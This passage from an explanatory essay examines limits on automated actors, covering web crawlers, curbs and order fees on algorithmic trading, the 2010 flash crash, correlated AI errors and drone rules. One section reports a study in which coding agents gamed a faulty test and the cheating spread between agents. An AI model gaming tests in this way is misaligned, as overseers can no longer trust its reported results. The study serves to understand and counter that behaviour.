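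Whyte nevertheless granted a preliminary injunction, largely because a refusal would have encouraged other auction search sites to crawl eBay too. One crawler of this size hardly matters, but 40 of them would add about 60% to eBay's traffic. Imitation was a realistic worry because crawling takes little labor. A person who opened one listing every ten seconds for eight hours would see 2,880 a day, so replacing the crawler would have taken about 35 people, more than the 22 Bidder's Edge employed.

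The injunction was broader than necessary to protect eBay's servers, since a cap on requests would have been enough. It barred Bidder's Edge from using any automated program to copy eBay's auction database without written permission, so even one automated query a day would have violated it. The company could still use information it collected by hand, although eBay's user agreement by then prohibited manual copying too. Whyte also relied on eBay's right to exclude others from its property, which does not depend on how many requests a visitor makes or whether the visitor is a machine.

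Automated programs now account for a much larger share of traffic on some sites. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, report that the bandwidth Wikimedia uses for images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attribute this largely to programs that collect images for AI models. Crossref's API received around a billion requests a month, or about 390 a second on average, according to its *Announcing changes to REST API rate limits*. Requests had tripled in five years, while the number of records had grown by half. Crossref's figures do not separate human requests from automated ones, but few people query an API by hand.

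Extra load can do harm even if it never overwhelms a server by itself. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan on Wikimedia's sites, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, some of Wikimedia's connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Mueller and colleagues say that Wikimedia is equipped for such surges, but that steady growth in scraping by crawlers had left less spare capacity for them.

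Wikimedia may have caused some of this load itself. HaeB, a member of The Signpost's team, commented under the article by Mueller and colleagues that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted the whole collection had to request files one at a time. Mueller replied that crawlers also crawl material that is available for bulk download, because their operators prefer one tool that works on every website. If she is right, bulk downloads would reduce the load from considerate users, but the site would still need caps for the rest.

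### Neutral caps and their difficulties

Speed and volume are reasons to cap how much anyone may do, how fast, and for how long before a check, but they are not by themselves reasons to set separate limits for machines. A person with a fast tool can put as much load on a server as a script running at the same rate, and a script that makes three requests an hour adds hardly any. Wikimedia's March 2026 limits partly reflect this, since they exempt approved bots.

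The same limits disrupted the work of a human volunteer who had been making more than 100,000 edits a month with software tools, two of which stopped working for him. Kinzler (2026), a Wikimedia engineer, answered that Wikimedia did not want to break such tools but could not distinguish them from commercial scrapers. Kinzler added that the tools would work again if users logged in. On Wikitech-l (2026), Wikimedia's technical mailing list, another participant objected that the login system was a burden for home-made bots and that nobody had shown these bots were causing the problem.

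Neutral caps are harder to enforce when one operator can appear to be thousands of visitors. In December 2025 a user of the website for PmWiki, a program for building wikis, complained of frequent "Too many requests" messages. A reply in *Too many requests* (gnuzoo, 2025) explained that AI scrapers had been reaching the site from thousands of internet addresses. The site therefore allowed each address only ten requests in 20 seconds when the server was busy. A scraper with 5,000 addresses could still send 2,500 requests a second, while a person with one address could hit the limit by clicking through a few pages. If a site could reliably recognise scrapers, a rule aimed at them would spare that person. The case for such a rule depends on one operator's requests being hard to count, so it weakens if the site finds a better way to count them.

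Crossref has instead tried to measure load more precisely. Since 21 July 2026 its limits have depended on the type of request, according to its *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026). Crossref expected the change to affect only a few users, who were sending large numbers of complex requests from several addresses.

A cap on speed also misses errors that accumulate slowly while nobody is watching. A person who makes five wrong edits a minute will probably notice before long, but a program left running overnight at that rate can make 2,400 in eight hours. The remedy is to limit how many times anyone may repeat an action without a check, as the EU's throttle does for trading algorithms. Although such a limit would rarely affect people, it is justified by the lack of supervision, so a closely supervised program should be able to satisfy it.

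The argument's first premise, that people stop errors at human pace, applies only where stopping depends on people. In 2012 Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group, which stopped those strategies when they exceeded their profit and loss limits. If a similar mechanism had stopped the router after one second, Knight would have lost about $170,000, based on the average rate of loss.

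## What curbs on automated trading achieved

Exchanges and regulators have introduced limits on automated trading on known dates and kept records of orders before and after, so economists can measure the effects of these limits more precisely than in most other fields. They mostly look at the spread (the gap between the highest price any buyer offers and the lowest any seller will accept), depth (the quantity on offer at the quoted prices), price impact (how far a trade moves the price against the trader) and volatility (how much prices fluctuate). When the spread is narrow, depth is large and price impact is low, investors can trade cheaply and the market is called liquid. Volatility is harder to judge, since prices ought to move when there is news.

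Comparing a market before and after a limit can mislead, because something else may have changed at the same time. Many of the studies therefore use a control group of shares that the limit did not cover. If depth falls by 25% in the covered shares and by 5% in the others, the limit probably caused the 20-point difference.

### Rule 80A

The New York Stock Exchange adopted Rule 80A in 1988 in response to the crash of October 1987. The rule restricted program trading, in which a firm buys or sells a whole basket of shares at once. In the best-known form, index arbitrage, traders profit from gaps between the price of the shares in the S&P 500 index and the price of futures, contracts to trade the index at a later date. If futures are cheaper than the shares, traders buy futures and sell the shares. This closes the gap, but critics believed it also spread panic from the futures market to the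 stock exchange.

The SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (1999) describes the two parts the rule had by the 1990s. One part, the "sidecar", took effect when the main S&P 500 futures contract fell 12 points below its previous close. For five minutes, the exchange diverted program orders arriving through its electronic system into separate files. It paired buy orders with sell orders and reported any imbalance to the dealer in charge of each stock before the orders could trade.

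The "collar", added in 1990, restricted index arbitrage whenever the Dow Jones Industrial Average moved 50 points from its previous close. After a fall, arbitrageurs could sell a share only at a price above the last different price, so their sales could not push the price down further. After a rise, a matching restriction applied to buying. The exchange lifted the collar once the Dow returned to within 25 points of the previous close.

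The sidecar applied only to orders sent electronically, so it depended partly on automation. The collar applied to every index arbitrage order, however it reached the trading floor, but not to programs that followed other strategies. Its results are therefore better evidence about restricting one strategy than about restricting machines as such.

The collar's 50-point trigger became easier to reach as share prices rose. The exchange imposed the collar nine times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007). In 1999 the exchange changed the trigger to 2% of the Dow, which would have cut the 1998 total to 42. It abolished the sidecar at the same time. Firms had entered few program orders while a sidecar was in force, and the SEC's staff had found that the sidecar had "no discernible effect" on the sharp fall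 of 27 October 1997. The exchange repealed the rest of Rule 80A in October 2007.

The most detailed study of the collar is *Another Day, Another Collar* (Overdahl and McMillan, 1997), a working paper from the US Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator. It compares 39 occasions when the collar took effect in the middle of the trading day with a control group of 27 earlier days when the Dow had moved 50 points but no collar existed.

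The collar clearly reduced index arbitrage. On falling days, arbitrage sales dropped from $124 million in the 90 minutes before the trigger to $45 million in the 90 minutes after it. On the control days, they rose from about $100 million to $130 million. The collar therefore cut sales to about 28% of what Overdahl and McMillan would have expected. Spreads changed about as much as they did on the control days.

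Price gaps between shares and futures still closed, but more slowly. Overdahl and McMillan estimate that movements in share prices closed about 13% of the remaining gap each minute before the trigger and 7% after it. If only share prices had moved, half of a gap would have taken about nine minutes to close instead of five.

The studies disagree about volatility. Overdahl and McMillan found that, relative to the control days, minute-by-minute volatility in share prices fell by about 50% on falling days and nearly 20% on rising days. They doubted that this was much of a benefit, because futures prices did not become less volatile and share prices took longer to reach the level that futures already indicated. A share that falls by 1% in ten small steps looks less volatile from minute to minute than one that falls by 1% at once, but its owner loses the same amount in both cases.

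Goldstein (2015), in *Circuit Breakers, Trading Collars, and Volatility Transmission Across Markets*, assessed the rule more favorably, finding a small but statistically significant fall in intraday volatility and concluding that the collar had partly shielded the stock market from the futures market. The effect was larger in rising markets than in falling ones, which is the opposite of Overdahl and McMillan's pattern and limits the collar's value in a crash. Ergun (2009), in *NYSE Rule 80A restrictions on index arbitrage and market linkage*, found that the collar failed to separate the two markets. Volatility also passed in both directions between them, which undermines the idea that it spread systematically from futures to stocks.

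Even by Goldstein's estimate, the collar achieved little. It also singled out one strategy among many, which the SEC had said in 1999 "may make little sense". By 2007 the exchange itself believed that the collar had no effect on volatility.

### Italy's fee on orders

In 2012 several exchanges and regulators tried to discourage traders from sending huge numbers of orders that they soon cancelled. They suspected that some of these orders were meant to mislead other traders, and processing them took computing capacity. But market makers, who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the spread between the two prices, have an innocent reason to cancel orders. Suppose a market maker is offering to sell a share at €10.01 when good news raises its value to €10.10. Unless it cancels the offer in time, a faster trader will buy the share and gain nine cents at its expense. If a fee makes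 updating offers expensive, the market maker may protect itself by quoting a wider spread or offering fewer shares.

The Italian stock exchange, Borsa Italiana, introduced a fee on high order-to-trade ratios on 2 April 2012, at the request of the country's securities regulator. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) reports that the exchange calculated one ratio per member firm per day, counting every order the firm entered for itself or for a client. A firm paid one cent for each order above 100 per trade. The rate rose to two cents above 500 orders per trade and 2.5 cents above 1,000. A firm that made 1,000 trades and sent 150,000 orders would have paid for 50,000 of them, or €500.

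The fee could not exceed €1,000 a day per firm, a small sum for a high-speed trading firm. Even so, the market's average daily ratio fell from between 30 and 200 to ten or less, and the fee raised almost no money. Friederich and Payne suspect that the few firms concerned did not want to provoke the regulator into harsher measures. If so, the results reflect official disapproval as well as the fee.

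Friederich and Payne measured the fee's effect on the market by comparing 51 Italian shares with 51 similar ones from France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, over two months before the fee and two months after. Spreads did not change relative to the control group, but depth fell by about 20% at the best prices and by about 30% across the best five. Price impact rose by around 45%, and the value of trading fell by about 10%.

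An investor buying a few shares would hardly have noticed, while one buying many would have run out of shares at the quoted price sooner. Depth fell almost as much when Friederich and Payne included quotes from rival venues that charged no such fee, so traders moving to those venues can account for only a small part of the fall.

These losses may not have lasted. Capelle-Blancard (2015), in *Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?*, compared Italian shares with German ones from 2011 to 2013 and found that the fee had no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility. He too found a fall in the value of trading when he compared only four months, but the fall disappeared over the longer period.

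The two studies conflict only in part. Both found that spreads stayed the same, and Capelle-Blancard did not measure order book depth, where Friederich and Payne found some of the largest losses. His measure of price impact used daily prices, while theirs followed the price over the next ten trades. A longer period helps distinguish temporary effects from lasting ones, but it also gives other events more time to affect the results. For example, Italy introduced a tax on share transactions in March 2013, and Capelle-Blancard had to estimate its effect separately.

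### One Canadian fee, two verdicts

Canada's fee took effect on 1 April 2012, a day before Italy's, but its purpose was to recover the regulator's costs. The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada, which supervised trading, had previously charged the firms it oversaw according to their trading. It now also charged them for messages, which include new orders, changes and cancellations. Firms paid for every message, with no exemption for staying below a set ratio.

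The charge was only about $0.00022 per message in the first month, so changing an order 100 times cost about two cents. Yet the number of trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30%, and spreads widened by 9%. Firms did not know the rate in advance, because it depended on how many messages everyone else sent. Malinova, Park and Riordan believe this uncertainty explains why such a small fee had such a large effect (*Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, 2013).

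Malinova and colleagues changed their conclusion about small investors between versions of their paper. In 2013 they reported that retail investors paid no more than before when they traded at once at the quoted price, but earned less on orders left waiting at a set price. A later version, Malinova, Park and Riordan's *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, reports that spreads widened by 13%, retail investors paid spreads 9% larger than before, and trading costs rose by almost 29% for institutions that traded at the quoted price. Both versions found wider spreads, but the harm to small investors depends on which analysis one accepts.

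Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, found that the same fee helped some investors. They studied about 1.2 million large trades by institutions such as mutual funds and pension funds. These institutions commonly split a large purchase into many small orders to hide it from other traders. But high-speed traders can often detect the pattern and buy the same share, which raises the price before the institution has finished buying.

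After the fee took effect, high-speed traders sent about 20% fewer messages a day, and the price impact of large trades fell by about 15%. But the part of the trading cost that is the same percentage for trades of every size rose by about 0.03% of the trade's value. This added about $30 to the cost of trading $100,000 of shares, and an institution making a trade that size gained little from the lower price impact. Overall, trades below about $2 million became more expensive and larger ones became cheaper.

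A fee that widens spreads can still save money for a pension fund. Korajczyk and Murphy found the largest reduction in price impact, about 28%, among the institutions whose past trades had been most profitable. They suggest that these investors had the most to lose when high-speed traders inferred what they knew. If the fee lets them keep more of the profit from their research, they may do more of it, which may make prices more accurate. But Korajczyk and Murphy did not measure this.

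### Exemptions in Oslo and India

The Oslo Stock Exchange tried to discourage rapid cancellations without penalising market makers. From September 2012 it charged 0.05 kroner for each message above 70 per completed order, measured over a month. According to *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018), the exchange counted orders cancelled within a second and changes that made a new order less attractive. It did not count orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second, or changes that improved an order's price or increased its quantity. It also ignored completed orders worth less than 500 kroner, so a firm could not use tiny trades to lower its ratio of messages to completed orders.

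Under these rules a market maker could keep its quotes in line with the market at a lower cost. When a share rises, the market maker raises both its buying price and its selling price. The higher buying price is better for sellers, so only the change to the selling price can count towards the ratio. If the market is quiet, both quotes stay in place for longer than a second, so neither counts.

Traders appear to have responded to the fee. Where a firm had sent more than 50 orders per trade in a share in May 2012, its ratio of orders to trades in that share was about 36% lower on average in September. The fee may not explain the whole drop, because unusually high ratios tend to fall anyway.

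Jørgensen and colleagues compared shares that had high ratios before the fee with shares whose ratios were too low for the fee to matter. They found no significant difference in how spreads, depth or volatility changed, though the estimates for depth were too imprecise to rule out some harm. When they compared Oslo with rival venues that traded the same shares, they found no sign that Oslo had become less liquid.

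India's National Stock Exchange applied two very different order-to-trade fees within three years, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas studied both in *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?* The exchange introduced the first fee itself, in October 2009, because some members were sending so many orders for futures and options that they slowed down trading for everyone else. That fee covered all participants and all types of order above a threshold. The regulator SEBI ordered the second fee in July 2012 because it was concerned about the growth of algorithmic trading. This fee covered only algorithmic orders more than 1% away from the last traded price, and market makers were exempt.

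For each fee, Aggarwal and colleagues compared futures on about 40 shares with a similar number of shares that had no futures. After the 2009 fee, the average number of messages per trade fell by about four, from 26. Depth rose by 14–15%, and the study's measure of the spread narrowed by about 0.06 percentage points, from 0.19%. Volatility also fell. Prices seemed to absorb new information more slowly over short intervals, but not over intervals longer than 30 minutes.

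The 2012 fee did not significantly change the overall ratio of messages to trades. Firms could avoid the fee by moving their orders closer to the market price, without sending fewer orders. Traders responded by placing a smaller share of their orders outside the 1% limit, a drop of about 13 percentage points relative to the control group. Quoted spreads narrowed and volatility fell, but the other measures of liquidity did not change significantly.

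The control group is a weakness of both Indian comparisons. Futures and shares are different products, so anything else that affected only futures during those months would look like an effect of the fee. Aggarwal and colleagues chose shares without futures because some traders reacted to the 2009 fee by moving to the ordinary share market, where orders were free. Using the same companies' shares as controls would have made the fee look more effective at reducing orders than it was.

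### Why the results differ

Aggarwal and colleagues, like Jørgensen and colleagues, argue that the design of a fee determines its effect. One difference between the designs is whether a market maker could keep its quotes up to date without paying.

| Fee | Could a market maker update quotes free of charge? | Main change in liquidity |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2012 | Only up to 100 orders per trade | Depth fell, at least at first |
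| Canada, 2012 | No | Spreads widened, but the largest trades became cheaper |
| Oslo, 2012 | Often, if the quote lasted over a second or the change improved it | No significant change |
| India, 2009 | Only up to a threshold | Depth rose and spreads narrowed |
| India, 2012 | Yes, within 1% of the last price | Little change |

Four of the five fees fit a simple account in which charging market makers reduces liquidity and exempting them prevents the harm. India's first fee doesn't fit, because liquidity improved even though the fee applied to everyone, much like Italy's.

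The explanation may lie in who was sending the excess orders. In India, the group that cut its ratio most included retail traders and informal fund managers, but no institutions or firms trading on their own account. Firms trading on their own account, some of which acted as market makers, did not significantly change their ratios. They also gained the most from the fee, because they lost less money to faster traders.

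The excess orders in Europe may have come from market makers. Friederich and Payne cite research showing that market making accounted for over 80% of the orders that high-speed firms sent in the Swedish market. In a market like that, a general fee on orders falls mainly on the firms that supply depth. An exchange would therefore need to know who sends its excess orders, and why, before it could predict a fee's effect.

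The 2009 fee also addressed a problem the exchange had already observed, an overloaded system. SEBI's fee responded to a general worry about algorithms, and it was the only asymmetric limit of the five. The others applied to human traders as well, even though few people could send 100 orders for every trade. This is only weak evidence that neutral limits work better, because SEBI's fee also exempted every order near the market price, which might have made a neutral fee just as ineffective.

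Success also depends on the purpose of the fee. If the aim is to reduce messages, Canada's fee worked well, and Italy's sharply reduced the ratio. But none of the studies calculates how much exchanges or other traders saved on computers as a result, so they cannot show whether those savings outweighed the harm from wider spreads or lower depth.

### Changing the speed of trading

Exchanges have also sped up trading, which lets researchers study the effects of speed itself. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began updating its quotes automatically instead of manually. Malinova and colleagues cite research by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, who found that the resulting growth in algorithmic trading improved liquidity. But according to Friederich and Payne, studies of later speed upgrades in New York and on the Nordic exchanges found that slower traders became more likely to lose to better-informed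 ones.

These findings are compatible if speed helps most when it lets market makers update their quotes, and does harm when it lets others trade against outdated ones. An asymmetric speed bump is meant to keep the benefit without the harm. Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, delays orders that take existing quotes, so that when news arrives, a market maker has a moment to withdraw an outdated offer before a faster trader can accept it. This is a neutral limit because it applies to the same kind of order whether a person or a program sends it.

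Such a delay should allow market makers to quote narrower spreads, because they lose less to faster traders. But it could also make the quotes less reliable. When an institution buys shares on several exchanges at once, a market maker may see the first purchase and withdraw its offer on the delayed exchange. The displayed spread would then be narrower than the one the institution could get.

Aggarwal and colleagues cite two studies of the speed bump on TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues found in 2017 that it worsened trading conditions, both on TSX Alpha and on exchanges without a speed bump. Anderson and colleagues found in 2021 that it slightly improved liquidity, but that TSX Alpha lost considerable market share. A speed bump on one exchange can therefore affect investors who never trade there, and a study of that exchange alone would miss part of the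 effect.

### Rare crashes

Regulators often justify limits on automated trading by the danger of a crash, but studies of average trading conditions provide very little evidence about crashes. If a severe crash happens once every ten years on average, a four-month study has about a 3% chance of including one, and a three-year study has about a 26% chance. Even if a fee halved the risk, economists would need many decades of data to notice. A fee that made trading slightly more expensive every day might still be worthwhile if it prevented a single severe crash, but none of these studies could detect that benefit.

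The evidence on Rule 80A has the same gap, although the exchange adopted the rule because of a crash. Overdahl and McMillan excluded the days on which the futures market's own circuit breakers took effect, because they could not have separated the effects of the two measures. This was sensible for measuring the rule's ordinary effects, but it removed some of the most extreme days. They also declined to test the claim that the rule had prevented crashes, because no recognised model of trading made it testable.

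Order-to-trade fees would also do little about some of the worst malfunctions. A faulty program that keeps buying shares can have a low order-to-trade ratio because its orders turn into trades, as millions of Knight Capital's did. The fee might reduce the risk of overloading an exchange's computers, but it does not limit how much one program can buy or sell. Average spreads in calm months also cannot show whether market makers will keep quoting during a sudden fall such as the flash crash of 2010.

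## Many automated actors making the same move

A trading program can stay within every limit on its own speed and size and still contribute to a crash if many other programs sell at once. Actors' behaviour is correlated when they tend to act alike or make the same mistakes, whatever speed they act at. Suppose a thousand pension funds use copies of one AI model to review their investments on the first of each month, and the model wrongly rates a safe bond as risky. Each fund places one order to sell. A rate limit would not block any of these orders, but the bond may have few buyers that day.

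Take ten actors, each of which fails on 1% of days:

| | Independent actors | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that at least two fail | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

Using copies of one automated actor instead of independent ones doesn't change the average number of failures. Failures happen on fewer days, but on those days every copy fails. If ten failures do exactly ten times as much harm as one, the average harm doesn't change either. It increases in systems where working actors normally cover for one that has failed, as other traders do when one stops buying.

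### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in just over half an hour. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises a report on the crash by SEC and Commodity Futures Trading Commission staff.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Investors were already worried about European government debt, and buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from $6 billion that morning to about $2.65 billion. The group's algorithm aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The group had taken five hours to complete an earlier sale of similar size, using manual trading as well as algorithms.

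High-speed traders were among the first buyers. They rarely hold more than a few thousand contracts, so after accumulating about 3,300 they began to sell, often to one another. This raised trading volume, which made the fund's algorithm sell faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000 because the same contracts keep changing hands, an algorithm set to sell 9% of volume increases its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even though no new buyers have arrived. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, high-speed traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

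By then, waiting buy orders had fallen to $58 million. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, and an auction set the reopening price. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4% in the next 23.

Many individual shares were still falling. Firms' automated systems had shut themselves down because prices were moving sharply, and staff had to decide whether the data were wrong and whether it was safe to resume. Some firms stopped buying altogether. A few shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, because the only orders left were placeholders that nobody had expected to trade against. Exchanges and FINRA later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

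Each firm's shutdown was a sensible precaution. The official report concluded that one firm's withdrawal may hardly affect a market, but that a crisis can develop if many withdraw at once. The kill switches that limit the damage from one faulty program can therefore add to the damage when many firms use them at the same time.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records of every E-mini trade and concluded that high-speed traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by buying or selling ahead of slower participants. In a later version, Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders did not change how they traded as prices fell. A control designed to detect unusual behaviour by one of these firms might therefore not have been triggered. Limits on individual actors still have a use, though, because a price limit on the fund's algorithm might have prevented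 much of the crash.

### Why circuit breakers bind everyone

The United States already had a circuit breaker for the whole stock market in 2010. The Dow fell as much as 9.16% below its previous close, which was not enough to trigger it, according to testimony by Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC. In June 2010 exchanges began a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

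The market-wide thresholds for halting trading are now falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The broker E*TRADE explains that a 7% fall before 3:25 p.m. stops trading in shares, options and index futures for 15 minutes.

These limits are neutral, unlike Rule 80A's collar, which applied only to index arbitrage. A halt for machines alone would remove many of the buyers as well as the sellers, and anyone still trading by hand might get prices as absurd as those of 6 May. With a neutral halt, the exchange also doesn't have to work out who started the fall. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the rules halted the whole market four times, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

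A trading pause helps most when a temporary shortage of buyers has pushed prices down, because it gives buyers time to return. It does not correct a mistaken belief, so if a thousand funds still rely on the same faulty model after 15 minutes, they will go on selling.

### Why firms choose the same model

When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical crops that a single disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can do harm even without a shock of that kind. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with a more accurate, shared algorithm.

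An example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose two recruiters are each assessing the same three applicants, only one of whom is good. Each recruiter ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. An algorithm ranks the good applicant first 63% of the time, second 25% and last 12%. The recruiters' errors are independent, and the two weak applicants are equally likely to be overrated.

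If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its first two choices, so one of them gets the good applicant 88% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm gets the good applicant 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter judges the remaining two applicants afresh and picks the good one 72.5% of the time. One of the two firms therefore gets the good applicant 89% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.725 = 0.89).

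The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the good applicant, averaged over going first and going second:

| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a recruiter | 44.5% | 43.4% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 46.6% | 44.0% |

Each firm has a better chance with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 44.0% chance instead of the 44.5% it would have had if both had used recruiters. The best combined result, 90%, comes when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a recruiter, but the firm with the recruiter would want to switch.

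The loss in this example is small, as it is in some of Kleinberg and Raghavan's. In one, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, everyone gains from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The theory is better at explaining why firms converge on one model than at showing that the everyday loss is large.

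Buying models from different companies may not restore much independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research had typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If n forecasters have errors of similar size, and r is the correlation between any two of them, averaging their forecasts is about as good as averaging this many independent ones:

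n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten forecasters are worth about 1.3 independent ones at a correlation of 0.77, and about 3.6 at 0.2. More accurate models make fewer errors, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to agree more when they are wrong, so using them may not solve the problem.

### The Bank of England's concern

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in a speech on 30 June 2026 that AI agents that respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could amplify price swings when markets are under stress (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She asked whether markets would need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a specific rule, and she noted that trading firms so far used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk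 work such as research.

Breeden pointed to Project Logos, a simulation in which AI agents manage investment portfolios. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare agents built on language models with managers that follow fixed rules, and study what makes their decisions more or less alike (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). BIS plans a proof-of-concept report but does not appear to have published results yet.

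Other simulations have had mixed results. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random, and prices followed the asset's true value more closely. Correlated trading can thus be useful when the traders are right. But *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) cites a simulation in which models that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together. None of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) measured herding in live trading by AI agents.

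### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also come to behave alike by seeing one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions told them not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

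Working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record. At those rates, about one agent in a team of 16 would cheat in the first case and about 15 in the second. Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

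Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. The timing of the warning also mattered. In a separate experiment with teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already accepted it.

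The results depended heavily on the task and the model. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments that included it, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The teammate's code also showed agents how to pass a test that they could not pass without cheating, which may explain some of the copying.

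Even so, a developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna only on its own would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team. A cap on each agent's actions would not have helped, since an agent can pass on a cheat in a single submission. Vaid suggests that a system should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings should reach the team before then.

### People herd too

People also panic together, and bank runs happened long before computers. AI agents may be less prone to following the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic experiments on herding in investment decisions with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on their own information and herded less than human subjects had, but they could still herd when instructed to maximise profit.

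This is consistent with the evidence of correlated errors, because agents can make the same mistake without following each other. Each participant in the herding experiments had private information, but a thousand copies of one model may all read the same news, ignore the crowd, and still reach the same wrong conclusion. AI agents could therefore fail together more often than people even if they herd less.

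People who use the same tools can make the same mistakes, as automated agents can. If a thousand human advisers ask one chatbot which bonds to sell, they may send much the same orders as a thousand agents would. Similarity is therefore a reason to limit dependence on a shared model, whether or not a person places the final order, but a weak reason to limit each automated actor differently from a human.

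### Limits on groups and suppliers

Limiting each actor separately does little if nobody tracks their combined total. If a payment company limits each AI agent to $10,000 a day, a thousand agents with the same fault can still send $10 million a day to the same fraudster. A limit on total exposure, such as the amount that all agents together may send to a new recipient, would catch this. The limit can cover humans as well, since the recipient is no less suspicious if people send the money. A fleet of agents run by one principal can be given a total limit for the same reason.

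Regulators can also supervise a supplier that many firms share. Britain has a regime for critical third parties, the outside companies on which the financial system depends. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the regime's powers were still unused in April 2026 and that the government expected to decide that year which companies to cover first. To measure dependence on one model, supervisors would need to know which model each firm uses. Tags like Germany's identify a firm's own algorithm, so two firms that rely on the same model could appear unrelated.

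A kill switch for a whole model would be riskier than one for a single program. If half the buyers in a market used the model, switching it off during a sell-off would remove them all at once, much as the automatic shutdowns did on 6 May 2010. Firms would need a tested fallback, and if they all chose the same one, they could still fail together.

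## Limits on drones and driverless cars until safety is shown

Regulators often restrict a new kind of machine because nobody yet knows how safe it is. Such a limit should end once the machine has a good enough safety record. But a machine can't build that record if regulators keep it out of the sky or off the roads, so they have to let it in before they know how safe it is and decide how tightly to restrict it in the meantime. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been admitting drones since 2012, in what FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes as a "phased, incremental approach".

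### Small drones and "see and avoid"

Pilots of crewed aircraft avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window. Under eCFR's *§ 91.113 Right-of-way rules*, everyone who operates an aircraft must "see and avoid" others whenever the weather permits, even when flying on instruments. Under the same section, when two aircraft of the same category converge, the one on the right has priority. Between categories, priority mostly goes to the aircraft that is harder to steer, so an aeroplane gives way to a glider, and both give way to a balloon.

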